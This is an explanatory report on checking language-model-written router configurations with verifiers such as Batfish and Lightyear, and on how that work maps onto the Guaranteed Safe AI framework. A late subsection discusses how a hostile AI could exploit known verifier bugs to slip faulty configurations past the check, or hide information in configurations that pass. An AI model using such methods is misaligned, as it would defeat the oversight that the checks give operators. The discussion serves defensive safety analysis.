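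When the verifier's parser doesn't support a valid command, an automatic loop can introduce a fault into the configuration. In another of their tests, Batfish reported `isis enable default` as invalid syntax, although an emulated Arista router accepted it. The line switches on IS-IS, an internal routing protocol similar to OSPF, on one interface. A language model given this error might delete the line, or replace IS-IS with a protocol that Batfish can parse but the operator did not want. Brown and colleagues report that some engineers who use Batfish to design networks also choose syntax because Batfish supports it.

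Krentsel and colleagues also surveyed 30 network engineers, of whom 30% had tried to use verification. Among those familiar with the tools, 74% named missing features or protocols as one of the biggest barriers. The sample was small and recruited mainly through online forums, but the complaint matches Google's experience.

### Wrong router behaviour in the model

A verifier can parse every line of a configuration and still predict the wrong behaviour. Brown and colleagues found that most of their problems came from behaviour that vendors do not document, and rarely from differences between minor versions of router software. For example, a configuration may apply a route map to a BGP neighbour without defining that route map anywhere. Batfish's developers have to program how the router treats that neighbour's routes, even though vendors do not document it.

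Batfish's developers build small test networks with both recommended and unusual configurations to find out how routers behave. They run these on real router software and compare the results daily with Batfish's. This has greatly reduced modelling errors, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee a correct model. Engineers choose the unusual cases from experience, and a language model may well write combinations that no engineer thought to test.

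*Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) automates the search for such errors. It generates valid Cisco and Juniper configurations, runs them both in a verifier and on virtual routers with the vendors' software, and compares the routing tables. It cannot try every configuration, so it limits each numerical setting to its minimum, maximum and one value in between, and makes sure every pair of settings appears together in some test. When the tables differ, it removes settings until it has a minimal configuration that still causes the difference.

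Metha found 62 bugs in three tools: 29 in Batfish, 30 in NV and 3 in C-BGP. The developers of Batfish and NV confirmed all 59 of theirs. Five of the Batfish bugs caused a crash, and the other 24 made Batfish compute wrong routes without warning.

One of the silent bugs could make Batfish approve a network with a security hole. In the paper's example, several zones connect to a backbone, and zone 51 contains critical infrastructure with addresses in 200.51.0.0/24. The other zones must not be able to reach it, so each of their border routers should have an ACL that blocks this traffic. Someone forgot the ACL in zone 10, but that zone's router still has an old line in its BGP settings:

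```
aggregate-address 128.0.0.0 128.0.0.0
```

The line tells the router to announce one summary route for the upper half of all IPv4 addresses, which includes zone 51. A Cisco router creates such a summary only if it already has a BGP route inside the range. It then also adds a route that discards any packet in the range for which it has no more specific route. The router in zone 10 has no BGP route inside the range, but Batfish counted a route from another source and created the summary anyway. It therefore predicted that zone 10 would discard all traffic for zone 51, and reported that zone 51 was isolated. On the real router, this traffic follows the default route to the backbone and arrives.

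Metha found errors in several other Cisco settings:

| Setting | Error in Batfish's model | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| `set community no-export` | Still announced a static route to outside neighbours after this setting had marked it as internal | Batfish reports that outsiders can reach a prefix when they cannot |
| `neighbor … maximum-prefix` | Kept a BGP session open after the neighbour had announced too many prefixes | Batfish reports that traffic arrives when the router would have closed the session |
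| `max-metric router-lsa` | Raised the cost of too many links | A router looks free of traffic and safe to restart when it is not |
| `distance` | Ignored changes to the router's preference between protocols | The predicted paths could be completely wrong |

Birkner and colleagues tested a 2020 version of Batfish, so its developers may have fixed these bugs since. The number of bugs also doesn't measure how often Batfish is wrong about real networks, since many never use the affected combinations.

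A single modelling error can make Batfish reject a correct configuration under one specification and accept a faulty one under another. Krentsel and colleagues connected three Arista routers in a line and gave one interface its address before the command `no switchport`, which makes the interface a routed one. The real router software accepted this order. Batfish's model required an interface to be routed before it could have an address, so Batfish ignored the address and reported that R2 could not reach R1. A repair loop would have sent the working file back to the language model to be fixed. If the specification had instead required that R2 not reach R1, the same error would have made Batfish accept a configuration that let the traffic through.

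### Timing and congestion

Some networks can settle on more than one set of routes. Brown and colleagues describe a common design with two border routers that, for certain prefixes, each prefer a route through the other. If both routers learn such a prefix from outside, the result depends on which router learns the prefix first and passes it on. Batfish controls the order in which its simulated routers exchange messages, so it always reaches the same result for the same files. This makes debugging easier, but the real network may settle on the other set. If a draft left out a packet filter at one of the two exits, Batfish might never send traffic through that exit and miss the error.

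A network can also perform badly before it reaches a correct final state. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case in Google's network involving RSVP-TE, a protocol that reserves capacity along a path. Two vendors' routers used timers that worked badly together. After a major link failed, the routers took so long to find new paths that the network was severely congested for tens of minutes. Batfish does not support RSVP-TE, and a check of the final forwarding tables would not reveal the delay.

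Correct forwarding tables can send more traffic over a link than it can carry. *Aether* (2026) notes that performance checks often have to combine an analysis of the network's structure with a simulator that predicts traffic.

### How many accepted configurations are wrong?

An invented example shows how much these missed errors matter. Suppose a language model writes 100 drafts. Forty are right, 50 have errors that the verifier can detect, and 10 have only errors that it cannot detect. Without a check, 60% of the configurations are wrong. The verifier rejects 50 drafts and accepts the other 50, of which 10 are wrong:

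10 / (40 + 10) = 20%

Suppose the model redrafts the 50 rejected configurations, with results in the same proportions as before. It produces 20 correct drafts, 25 that the verifier rejects, and 5 with errors it misses. The verifier has now accepted 60 correct configurations and 15 wrong ones, so the share of wrong ones is still 20%. If the loop continues in these proportions until every draft passes, it ends with 80 correct configurations and 20 wrong ones, so extra rounds increase the number of accepted configurations without reducing the share that are wrong.

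In general, if c drafts are right and h have only hidden errors, the share of wrong configurations among those accepted is

h / (c + h)

The number of detectable errors does not appear in this formula. The table shows how other changes would affect the result.

| Case | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, as above | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Another check catches half of the hidden errors | 40 | 5 | 11% |
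| The verifier also rejects 10 correct drafts | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| The model repairs all 50 rejected drafts, but 5 of them have hidden errors | 85 | 15 | 15% |
| The model repairs all 50 rejected drafts, but 20 of them have hidden errors | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| A better model makes no detectable errors but as many hidden ones | 90 | 10 | 10% |

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. For example, emulation could catch mistakes in Batfish's model of a router, but it would not help with a requirement that nobody wrote down.

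The two cases with repairs are closer to how the loops work, because the model usually corrects a rejected draft instead of starting again. A draft with a detectable error can also contain a hidden one, which will remain if the model fixes only what the verifier reports. The model may also fix the reported error in a way that passes the check but isn't what the operator wanted. In this example, repairs lower the share of wrong configurations only if fewer than one in five repaired drafts have a hidden error.

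With the better model in the last row, the verifier would accept every draft, but one in ten would be wrong. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the configurations are correct. To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would have to check accepted configurations with a method that does not share the verifier's gaps, such as hidden tests on emulated routers.

### A coding agent that extends the verifier

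Language models might also reduce hidden errors by improving the verifier. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, published in August 2026, Protogeros and colleagues have a coding agent add features to a verifier and correct its model of the network. The initial verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and translates BGP and simple shortest-path routing into constraints for a solver.

The agent needs a source of correct answers, which the paper calls an oracle. The oracle can be a set of emulated routers or another trusted program. It takes a set of configurations and one environment, meaning the working links and the outside announcements, and returns the routes on which the network settles. The verifier's model covers all environments at once, so it doesn't produce a single routing table to compare with the oracle's. Protogeros and colleagues therefore fix the environment e and ask the solver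 two questions. Let r₁ to rₙ be the oracle's routes and s₁ to sₙ the corresponding unknowns in the verifier's model. The solver should find a solution to

e ∧ r₁ = s₁ ∧ … ∧ rₙ = sₙ

This query tests whether the model allows the routes that the oracle computed. If the solver finds no solution, the model rules out something that really happens, and the verifier could "prove" that a network is safe by ignoring its actual behaviour. The solver should find no solution to

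e ∧ (r₁ ≠ s₁ ∨ … ∨ rₙ ≠ sₙ)

This query tests whether the model allows any other result. If it does, the verifier can raise false alarms about routes that never occur. Together, the two queries check that the model allows the oracle's result and no other. The method is limited to networks that can settle in only one way, so it does not cover the pair of border routers described above.

When either query fails, the coding agent receives the counterexample and edits the verifier. A program then reruns all the tests in case the edit broke something else. Once every test passes, another agent reads the new code and writes further tests that might expose a mistake. The loop ends when all tests pass and this agent has no more tests to suggest.

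Protogeros and colleagues used the method to add three features, each with two versions of the coding agent:

| Feature | Purpose | Oracle | Cost with Claude Opus 4.8 | Cost with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF areas | Divide an internal network into parts | Batfish | $41.80 | $35.80 |
| BGP route reflection | Lets some routers pass BGP routes on to others in the same network | Batfish | $30.10 | $18.70 |
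| L3VPN over EVPN | Keeps private networks separate on shared routers | Emulated FRRouting | $37.20 | $25.00 |

All six runs ended in full agreement with the oracle on 544 to 648 tests. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed on all three features.

Batfish was the oracle for two of the three features, but it is itself a hand-written model, so a verifier that agreed with it would also reproduce any bugs like those that Metha found. Only the L3VPN runs compared the verifier with real router software.

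### A rule that differed from the standard

The agents initially followed the published standard for route reflection, RFC 4456, when modelling how a router chooses between two otherwise equal routes. Under the standard, the router compares the routes' originator IDs, which identify the router that brought each route into the network, before the lengths of their cluster lists, which record the reflectors each route has passed through. The oracle used the opposite order, as does FRRouting, according to Protogeros and colleagues.

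Suppose two routes tie on every comparison up to and including internal cost. Route A has originator ID 10.0.0.9 and has passed through one reflector. Route B has originator ID 10.0.0.1 and has passed through two. Under the standard, a router compares originator IDs first and selects B, which has the lower ID. The oracle first compares the lists of reflectors each route has passed through, and selects A because its list is shorter. The agents changed their models only after the test-writing agent had produced cases in which the order of these two comparisons affected the result.

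This example also shows why it could be risky to have similar language models write both the configurations and the verifier. If a model had drafted a configuration on the assumption that routers follow RFC 4456, the configuration would have passed a check by the agents' early versions of the verifier, which were based on the same assumption. The comparison with an outside source of answers exposed the mistake.

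### Why passing every test is not proof

A verifier that passes 600 tests agrees with the oracle on those 600 combinations of configuration and environment. It is meant to reach conclusions about all failures and all outside announcements, but the tests cover only a tiny part of them. In five of the six runs, at least one round of new tests exposed errors in the agents' models after they had passed the initial set.

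The loop ends when the test-writing agent can't produce any new tests, and Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far the verifier is from being free of errors at that point. They suggest evaluating the tests by deliberately changing parts of the verifier's code. If every test still passes after a change, the tests don't really check the part that was changed.

They also point out that hand-written verifiers don't come with proofs either. Their developers rely on tests and expert review, which Metha's results show miss some errors. An automatically extended verifier may therefore be no worse than the existing ones, but six runs are too few to establish this.

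The tests also don't measure speed. For OSPF areas, Sonnet's version answered a query about a network of 18 routers in 0.16 seconds, while Opus's version hadn't finished after 20 minutes. When told to make the model scale, the Opus agent reduced the time to 0.4 seconds. A verifier that takes 20 minutes would be of little use in a loop that checks every draft.

### Rules from a proposer and a refuter

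*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè and Apostolaki, July 2026) presents TypoNet, which builds a model of a network from scratch, starting with the operator's records of devices, links, addresses and routing sessions. These records describe what the network contains but do not include general rules about how it behaves.

A language model called the Constructor proposes rules about how the network behaves, for example that a switch can't use a link if the interface at the other end is down. A second component, the Detractor, looks for counterexamples in evidence from the network, such as a measurement showing that traffic arrived where a proposed rule implied it could not. If it finds one, the Constructor must repair the rule. New rules can use only recorded facts and rules that have already passed, so the model of the network grows in layers. This model must also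 satisfy general requirements, such as the absence of forwarding loops.

Hè and Apostolaki tried this on an emulated network of 515 devices. TypoNet produced 128 rules in three hours for $18.60, and people had supplied seven of them. The Detractor found 214 counterexamples. The finished rules matched 97.4% of the behaviour that the researchers had held back for testing. Without the Detractor, the match fell to 41%. The Constructor still wrote plausible rules, but some never applied to any real state of the network.

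The researchers also planted 50 wrong rules, made by altering correct ones, and the Detractor caught 48. Altered rules may be easier to catch than errors that come from the model's own misunderstanding. Even the two missed rules matter, because a solver combines many rules to answer one query. One of the paper's queries used 23 rules across 11 steps through the network, and a single wrong rule could have made the answer wrong.

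For a network of 1,191 devices, 118 of the 128 rules needed no change. But these general rules leave out vendor-specific features, which Hè and Apostolaki say cause over 30% of production failures. TypoNet can add rules for these features by running experiments on emulated routers. The researchers also say that a model of the network that was correct when they built it can be out of date within hours, and a check against it may then certify a property that the network no longer has.

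### Should language models reason about networks?

Hè and Apostolaki argue that language models should translate networks into formal rules and leave the reasoning to a solver. Language models are good at converting one kind of text into another, and a program can test each translated rule against evidence. A long chain of reasoning is harder to check, and one early mistake can invalidate every later step. A solver does not make such mistakes, so if its answer is wrong, the error is in the rules or the facts, where someone can find and correct it.

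For example, an operator might want to switch off an interface in the core of a network. TypoNet's rules show that this would move video traffic to a backup link that already loses many packets, and would stop control traffic, which has no backup. The solver answered four questions about this network correctly, in 5 to 34 milliseconds each. A language model given the same facts in a single prompt answered only the simplest question correctly.

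Four questions make a very small test, and a single prompt is a weak baseline in 2026. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 with search tools traced single changes through very large networks almost without error. It did much worse when several changes interacted, which is the kind of problem where a solver should help most.

Translating is also less distinct from reasoning than the argument implies. To write rules for OSPF areas, the coding agents of Protogeros and colleagues had to work out what happens when a failure splits the central area, and they needed counterexamples to get it right. A model that writes a correct rule for such a case has done some reasoning about networks, even if a solver applies the rule later.

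The strongest results in the paper by Hè and Apostolaki come from agents that do both. Hè and Apostolaki gave language-model agents 96 faults to diagnose, along with 40 healthy networks. The agents worked either with or without TypoNet as a tool. They were scored on how well they identified the faulty devices using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faulty devices and healthy devices wrongly flagged as faulty.

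| GPT-5.6 Sol with | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No help from TypoNet | 0.672 |
| TypoNet's rules as plain text | 0.710 |
| TypoNet's rules in random order | 0.55 |
| TypoNet's rules and solver | 0.757 |

Nearly half of the improvement came from the written rules, which the model had to interpret itself, and the rest from the solver. On the hardest faults, where the symptom appeared far from the cause, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.82. Without TypoNet, the agents reported a fault in almost every healthy network. TypoNet reduced these false alarms to between a third and a half of that rate.

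The agent still decides what to investigate, which questions to send to the solver and what to conclude from the answers. The solver makes each deduction reliable, but the agent can ask about the wrong device or stop after finding one of two faults. Even with the solver, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well short of perfect.

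## How far this is a case of guaranteed-safe AI

Hè and Apostolaki have a language model write rules and leave the deductions to a solver. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and other AI safety researchers propose a similar division of labour for far more powerful AI systems. They argue that tests alone cannot show that such a system is safe, because testers can miss the inputs that make it fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety measures within a day. The researchers want developers to provide a mathematical guarantee instead.

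### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed-safe AI needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's output will affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. No output takes effect until the verifier has approved it. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside, so the approach could in principle work with an untrusted system.

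The definition also requires the specification to reflect the risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

A configuration loop has the same three components. Its world model is the verifier's model of routers and links. Its specification consists of rules about routing and reachability, which *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* writes as short formulas. If Path(s, c) is the path that traffic of type c takes from router s, then

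Reach(s, t, c) = Path(s, c) ends at t without a drop or a loop

Isolate(s, t, c) = ¬Reach(s, t, c)

Waypoint(s, t, w, c) = Reach(s, t, c) ∧ w ∈ Path(s, c)

The verifier is Batfish's query engine or Lightyear's constraint solver.

This mapping is an interpretation. None of the eight worked examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give is about routers, and networking researchers do not seem to describe their loops in these terms. The closest statement from the networking side is the survey's description of network operations as the "sharpest testbed" for claims about agent safety. The most similar of the eight examples is code translation, where a language model translates a program from C to Rust and the specification requires both versions to behave the same. Campion checks whether Cisco and Juniper configurations behave the same.

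### Where the parts fall on the framework's scales

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The right-hand columns below show the closest match from router configuration.

| Level | World model | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A language model with no checker |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that predicts traffic paths |
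| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | A verifier extended by a coding agent, before people audit it |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, fully audited by experts | Batfish, roughly |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | None |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Lightyear's treatment of outside announcements |

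Batfish's hand-written model is closest to Level 3, though nobody has fully audited it and it predicts one outcome instead of probabilities. It doesn't meet the definition of Level 4, which requires a proof of soundness, because Metha found that the tested version computed wrong routes. Dalrymple and colleagues also say, however, that hand-made models of well-understood settings would reach Level 4 or 5, which would place Batfish higher.

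The framework allows a system to mix levels, as Lightyear does. Lightyear's proofs hold for any announcements and any failed links, which is Level 5 reasoning about the outside world. But it relies on a hand-written model of what a router does with a route map.

| Level | Specification | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions | An engineer reads the draft |
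| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | INTA's comparison by a language model |
| 3 | Hand-written, for limited properties that are easy to formalise | The ban on transit between providers |
| 4 | Logic with neural components for human concepts | None |
| 5 | Written by AI in parts, all audited by people | Clarify's JSON specification |
| 6 | Hand-written and comprehensive | None |
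| 7 | Everything humans might want | None |

The ban on transit is a clear case of Level 3. Clarify's specification fits Level 5, because GPT-4 writes it and the user checks it, but it covers only one stanza and is not a better safeguard than the ban. The scale combines how people produce a specification with how much it covers, and Clarify's specification is at a high level only on the first. The old configuration in a translation task doesn't fit anywhere on the scale. It specifies all of a router's routing behaviour, but nobody wrote it as a statement of what is safe.

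| Level | Verifier | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | A language model's approval |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | A few pings after a change |
| 2 | Standardised tests | NetConfArena's hidden tests |
| 3 | Tests with randomised content | None |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | Metha, though it tests verifiers |
| 6–8 | Sampling that would eventually cover every case, with known coverage at Level 8 | None |
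| 9 | A sound limit on the probability of failure, including formal proof | Lightyear, Campion and Batfish's route-map queries |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | None |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Batfish's forwarding queries reach Level 9, but only for the one set of links and announcements that the user supplies. Such a query therefore counts as only one test when judging how the network behaves under all conditions.

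The framework also requires a proof certificate that outsiders can check. Batfish's empty answer to a route-map query is not such a certificate, so an outsider has to trust all of Batfish. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a program that checks finished proofs can be just a few hundred lines long. Some constraint solvers can already output their proofs, so a tool like Lightyear could probably provide certificates without changing its method.

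Some recent systems are much lower on the scale. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026), published in November, uses a language model to check drafts and leaves formal validation with tools such as Batfish to future work. A constraint solver has no content filter, but the paper warns that AI providers' filters may refuse to evaluate firewall rules or ACLs because they resemble material for an attack.

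### What a pass establishes

Let C be the configuration files, M the verifier's model of the network, E the set of environments it considers and φ the specification. A pass establishes that

φ(M(C, e)) is true for every e in E

A successful check shows that a particular property holds in a particular model of the network, for a particular set of inputs. A Batfish forwarding query covers only one combination of route announcements and failures, while a Lightyear proof covers every announcement and every failure.

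The result applies to the configuration C, not to the language model that wrote it. GPT-5.2 fully repaired only about a quarter of the networks in Cornetto, and one repair that passes is little evidence that the next one will. A gate can still make an unreliable model usable if no configuration can bypass it. The agents that Asadli and colleagues tested had no such gate, because they could submit a repair that the verifier had just found faulty.

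A pass also doesn't limit the error in M. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how such a limit would carry over to the real world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each accepted change to a network counts as a step and ε is 0.1%, the limit is about 90% after 100 changes and 37% after 1,000. For Batfish, ε is unknown and cannot be derived from the number of bugs that Metha found. The verifier can therefore give a definite answer about M, but not the probability for the network that the framework requires.

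### Why networks are a favourable case

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She thinks the approach suits domains such as electrical grids and supply chains, which have a solid scientific basis and are not dominated by chaotic dynamics. She does not recommend it for chatbots.

Networks fit her description well. Engineers built routers to follow published protocols, and where a product departs from the standard, they can run its software and observe the difference. Batfish can analyse thousands of devices in minutes. A configuration is a text file that has no effect until someone loads it, so an operator can finish the check first. A neighbouring network's announcements are unpredictable, but they can only be BGP messages, and a solver can reason about all possible BGP messages at once.

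Loading the files is harder to verify than the files themselves, because a large change reaches the routers one at a time. According to the survey, every intermediate state should therefore satisfy the specification too. For example, the operator of the network that labels routes from ISP1 with 100:1 and drops them at the exit to ISP2 may want to change the label to 200:1. Both the old and new pairs of files are correct, but if the exit router gets its new file first, it drops only routes labelled 200:1 while the routes from ISP1 still have 100:1, so they leak to ISP2. They also leak if the other router gets its new file first. The operator needs an intermediate version of the exit filter that drops both labels, and checking only the final files would not reveal that need.

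The survey's proposed gate also includes a score for the risk of each change:

Risk = α × Blast + β × Novelty + γ × (1 − Coverage)

Blast estimates how much of the network a change could affect, Novelty measures how far the change departs from known safe patterns, and Coverage measures how well the tests exercise the lines it touches. An agent can make the change only if the verifier passes it and the score is below a threshold. The score is a sensible addition because it accounts for gaps in the verifier, but its value depends on the weights. Rogers also scored the risk of the change that caused its 2022 outage, and that score was too low.

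### Proofs about a model and proofs about the world

Many of the objections to the framework that Ammann answers come from Andrew Dickson, whose main point is that a proof applies to a simplified model and not to the world. For example, engineers proved that the Perseverance rover's landing software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely.

Ammann agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be useful without being exact. It has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that only sets an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature.

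The two verifiers support different sides of this dispute. Lightyear overapproximates what neighbouring routers might do. Batfish relies on a single prediction of what a router will do, so its proof may be worthless if that prediction is wrong.

For Ammann's reply to cover the routers too, a verifier would have to allow for every plausible behaviour wherever the documentation is unclear. For example, it would check GPT-4's filter with four community conditions in one stanza under both the AND and the OR reading, and only the repaired version would pass. The drawback is that the verifier would sometimes reject a draft that works on the operator's actual routers.

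The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, criticizes the framework more sharply. Hatfield-Dodds took part in the workshop where the paper was drafted, but in a comment on Ammann's reply he calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Lightyear's six months on a cloud provider's network are evidence against his view, though only in a narrow domain. He also complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, then general AI systems to show that it is important. Router configuration is a closed domain, so success there does not resolve this complaint.

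Dickson also argues that a proof about the world needs complete data on its initial state. Ammann replies that a model can leave unknown quantities unspecified. Dickson's objection is weak for networks, because the operator has every configuration file and Lightyear leaves the neighbours' routes unspecified. The records can still go out of date, and hardware can fail in ways the model does not cover.

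Ammann recommends a monitor that compares the running system with the world model's predictions and switches to a safer fallback when they differ. A monitor is useful in a network because the guarantee depends on the model of the network, and the monitor can show when that model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea, but says a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The previous configuration is a natural fallback, but restoring it may be slow once the network has failed.

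### Does the framework promise zero risk?

Dickson reads advocates of guaranteed-safe AI as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the specification can contain probabilities. Ammann similarly distinguishes a yes-or-no proof from a proof that some probability stays below a limit.

Router verifiers mostly give yes-or-no proofs, but an operator could derive a probability from one. Suppose a verifier proves that a customer stays connected as long as at least one of two links works, and each link is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the customer is cut off

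0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of the time. If both cables run through the same duct, one digger can cut them together, and the true figure could be close to 1%. The proof about routing is still correct in that case. The error is in the assumption about the cables, which the framework would require the operator to state.

### Can AI systems help to build the models?

Dickson thinks AI will help with proofs well before it can help with the harder part, models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models for people to audit. The evidence from networking favours Ammann. Coding agents have extended a verifier at little cost, and TypoNet has built a model of a network with little human help.

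Both could test their work against a reliable reference, though, such as emulated routers or measurements from the network. In a field without one, mistakes like the route reflection error could go unnoticed.

### A drafter that wants to get past the check

The language models in the router experiments make accidental mistakes. Ammann has in mind much more dangerous systems that might manipulate people or copy themselves out of their developers' control.

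A hostile system could study Batfish's public code, find a setting that Batfish models wrongly, and exploit it. For example, it could use the bug in which an unused summary route made a critical zone look isolated. Accidental mistakes would rarely trigger such a bug, but a deliberate attack would trigger it every time. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ would help only if ε already allowed for an adversary who picks the worst case. A verifier's success against GPT-4's errors is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a hostile system.

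An AI system could also hide information in an output that passes the check. Ammann suggests proving that the output is the only correct one, so that the system can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. But many router configurations can satisfy the same specification. If each of 40 links could have either of two costs without violating the specification, the model could choose among 2⁴⁰ acceptable files and encode 40 bits. Much of this freedom would disappear if the language model only named the links and a solver set the costs by a fixed rule. ChatGosen already divides the work similarly, for accuracy.

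Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model. Ammann largely agrees, but the framework does not require such reasoning. The configuration loops support this, since Batfish checks the configurations GPT-4 writes without analysing the model itself.

### Biology and social settings

One worked example in the 2024 paper is a system that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The specification is to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxic substance, and the world model has to relate molecular structure to disease.

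Few of the advantages of networks carry over to human biology. Nobody wrote its rules, and it has no equivalent of loading the vendor's software into a virtual device. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

Ammann suggests asking a simpler question instead. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, a program would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts in exchange for a safe approximation.

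Like Lightyear, the proposal replaces one question about a whole system with many small checks. Lightyear's checks are enough because together they cover every way a route can enter the network. A biologist would need to show that the protein pairs also cover every way in, and would need a model of each pair that never misses a match. Even then, the result would not cover a sequence that codes for a toxin.

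Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes a more modest version in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would reject everything else. This works like a prefix list on a router. The check is easy, but the board still has to decide which sequences are harmless.

In social settings, it is hard to specify what people might do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow a whole set of human behaviours without predicting which will occur, much as Lightyear allows any announcement. But the BGP standard defines what an announcement can contain, and there is no such list for human behaviour. A set broad enough to be safe might make almost every action fail the check. A government also can't try a policy on a copy of the population and restore the old state if the policy goes badly.

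### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million research programme from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser, and Ammann directs it.

The original plan was to build what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. Teams would then apply it in industry. In its early call for proposals, ARIA named telecommunication networks as a possible application, along with energy networks and clinical trials.

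ARIA has since changed the programme. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis published in May 2026, that it did so because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled the £18 million part that would have developed specialised machine learning and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped the second phase of applications in physical industries, though the first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end.

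ARIA's programme now puts cybersecurity first. On 20 May 2026 ARIA invited one group of teams to build security-critical software with AI-assisted proofs and another to attack it. It has not yet announced the winners, but it now accepts further proposals from builders on a rolling basis. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner will try to break what they build. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

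Telecommunications remains on the list of areas the programme might reach later, and an appendix to the thesis gives "telecommunications network optimisation" as an example. The thesis does not mention router configuration. Its tools could still be useful there, because Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants software that shows people edge cases and counterexamples before they approve a specification. Clarify does this on a small scale when it asks where to put a stanza. The cybersecurity call might also suit a team that wanted to prove a network verifier's code correct, although the proof would show only that the code matches its written model of a router, not that a Cisco router matches that model.
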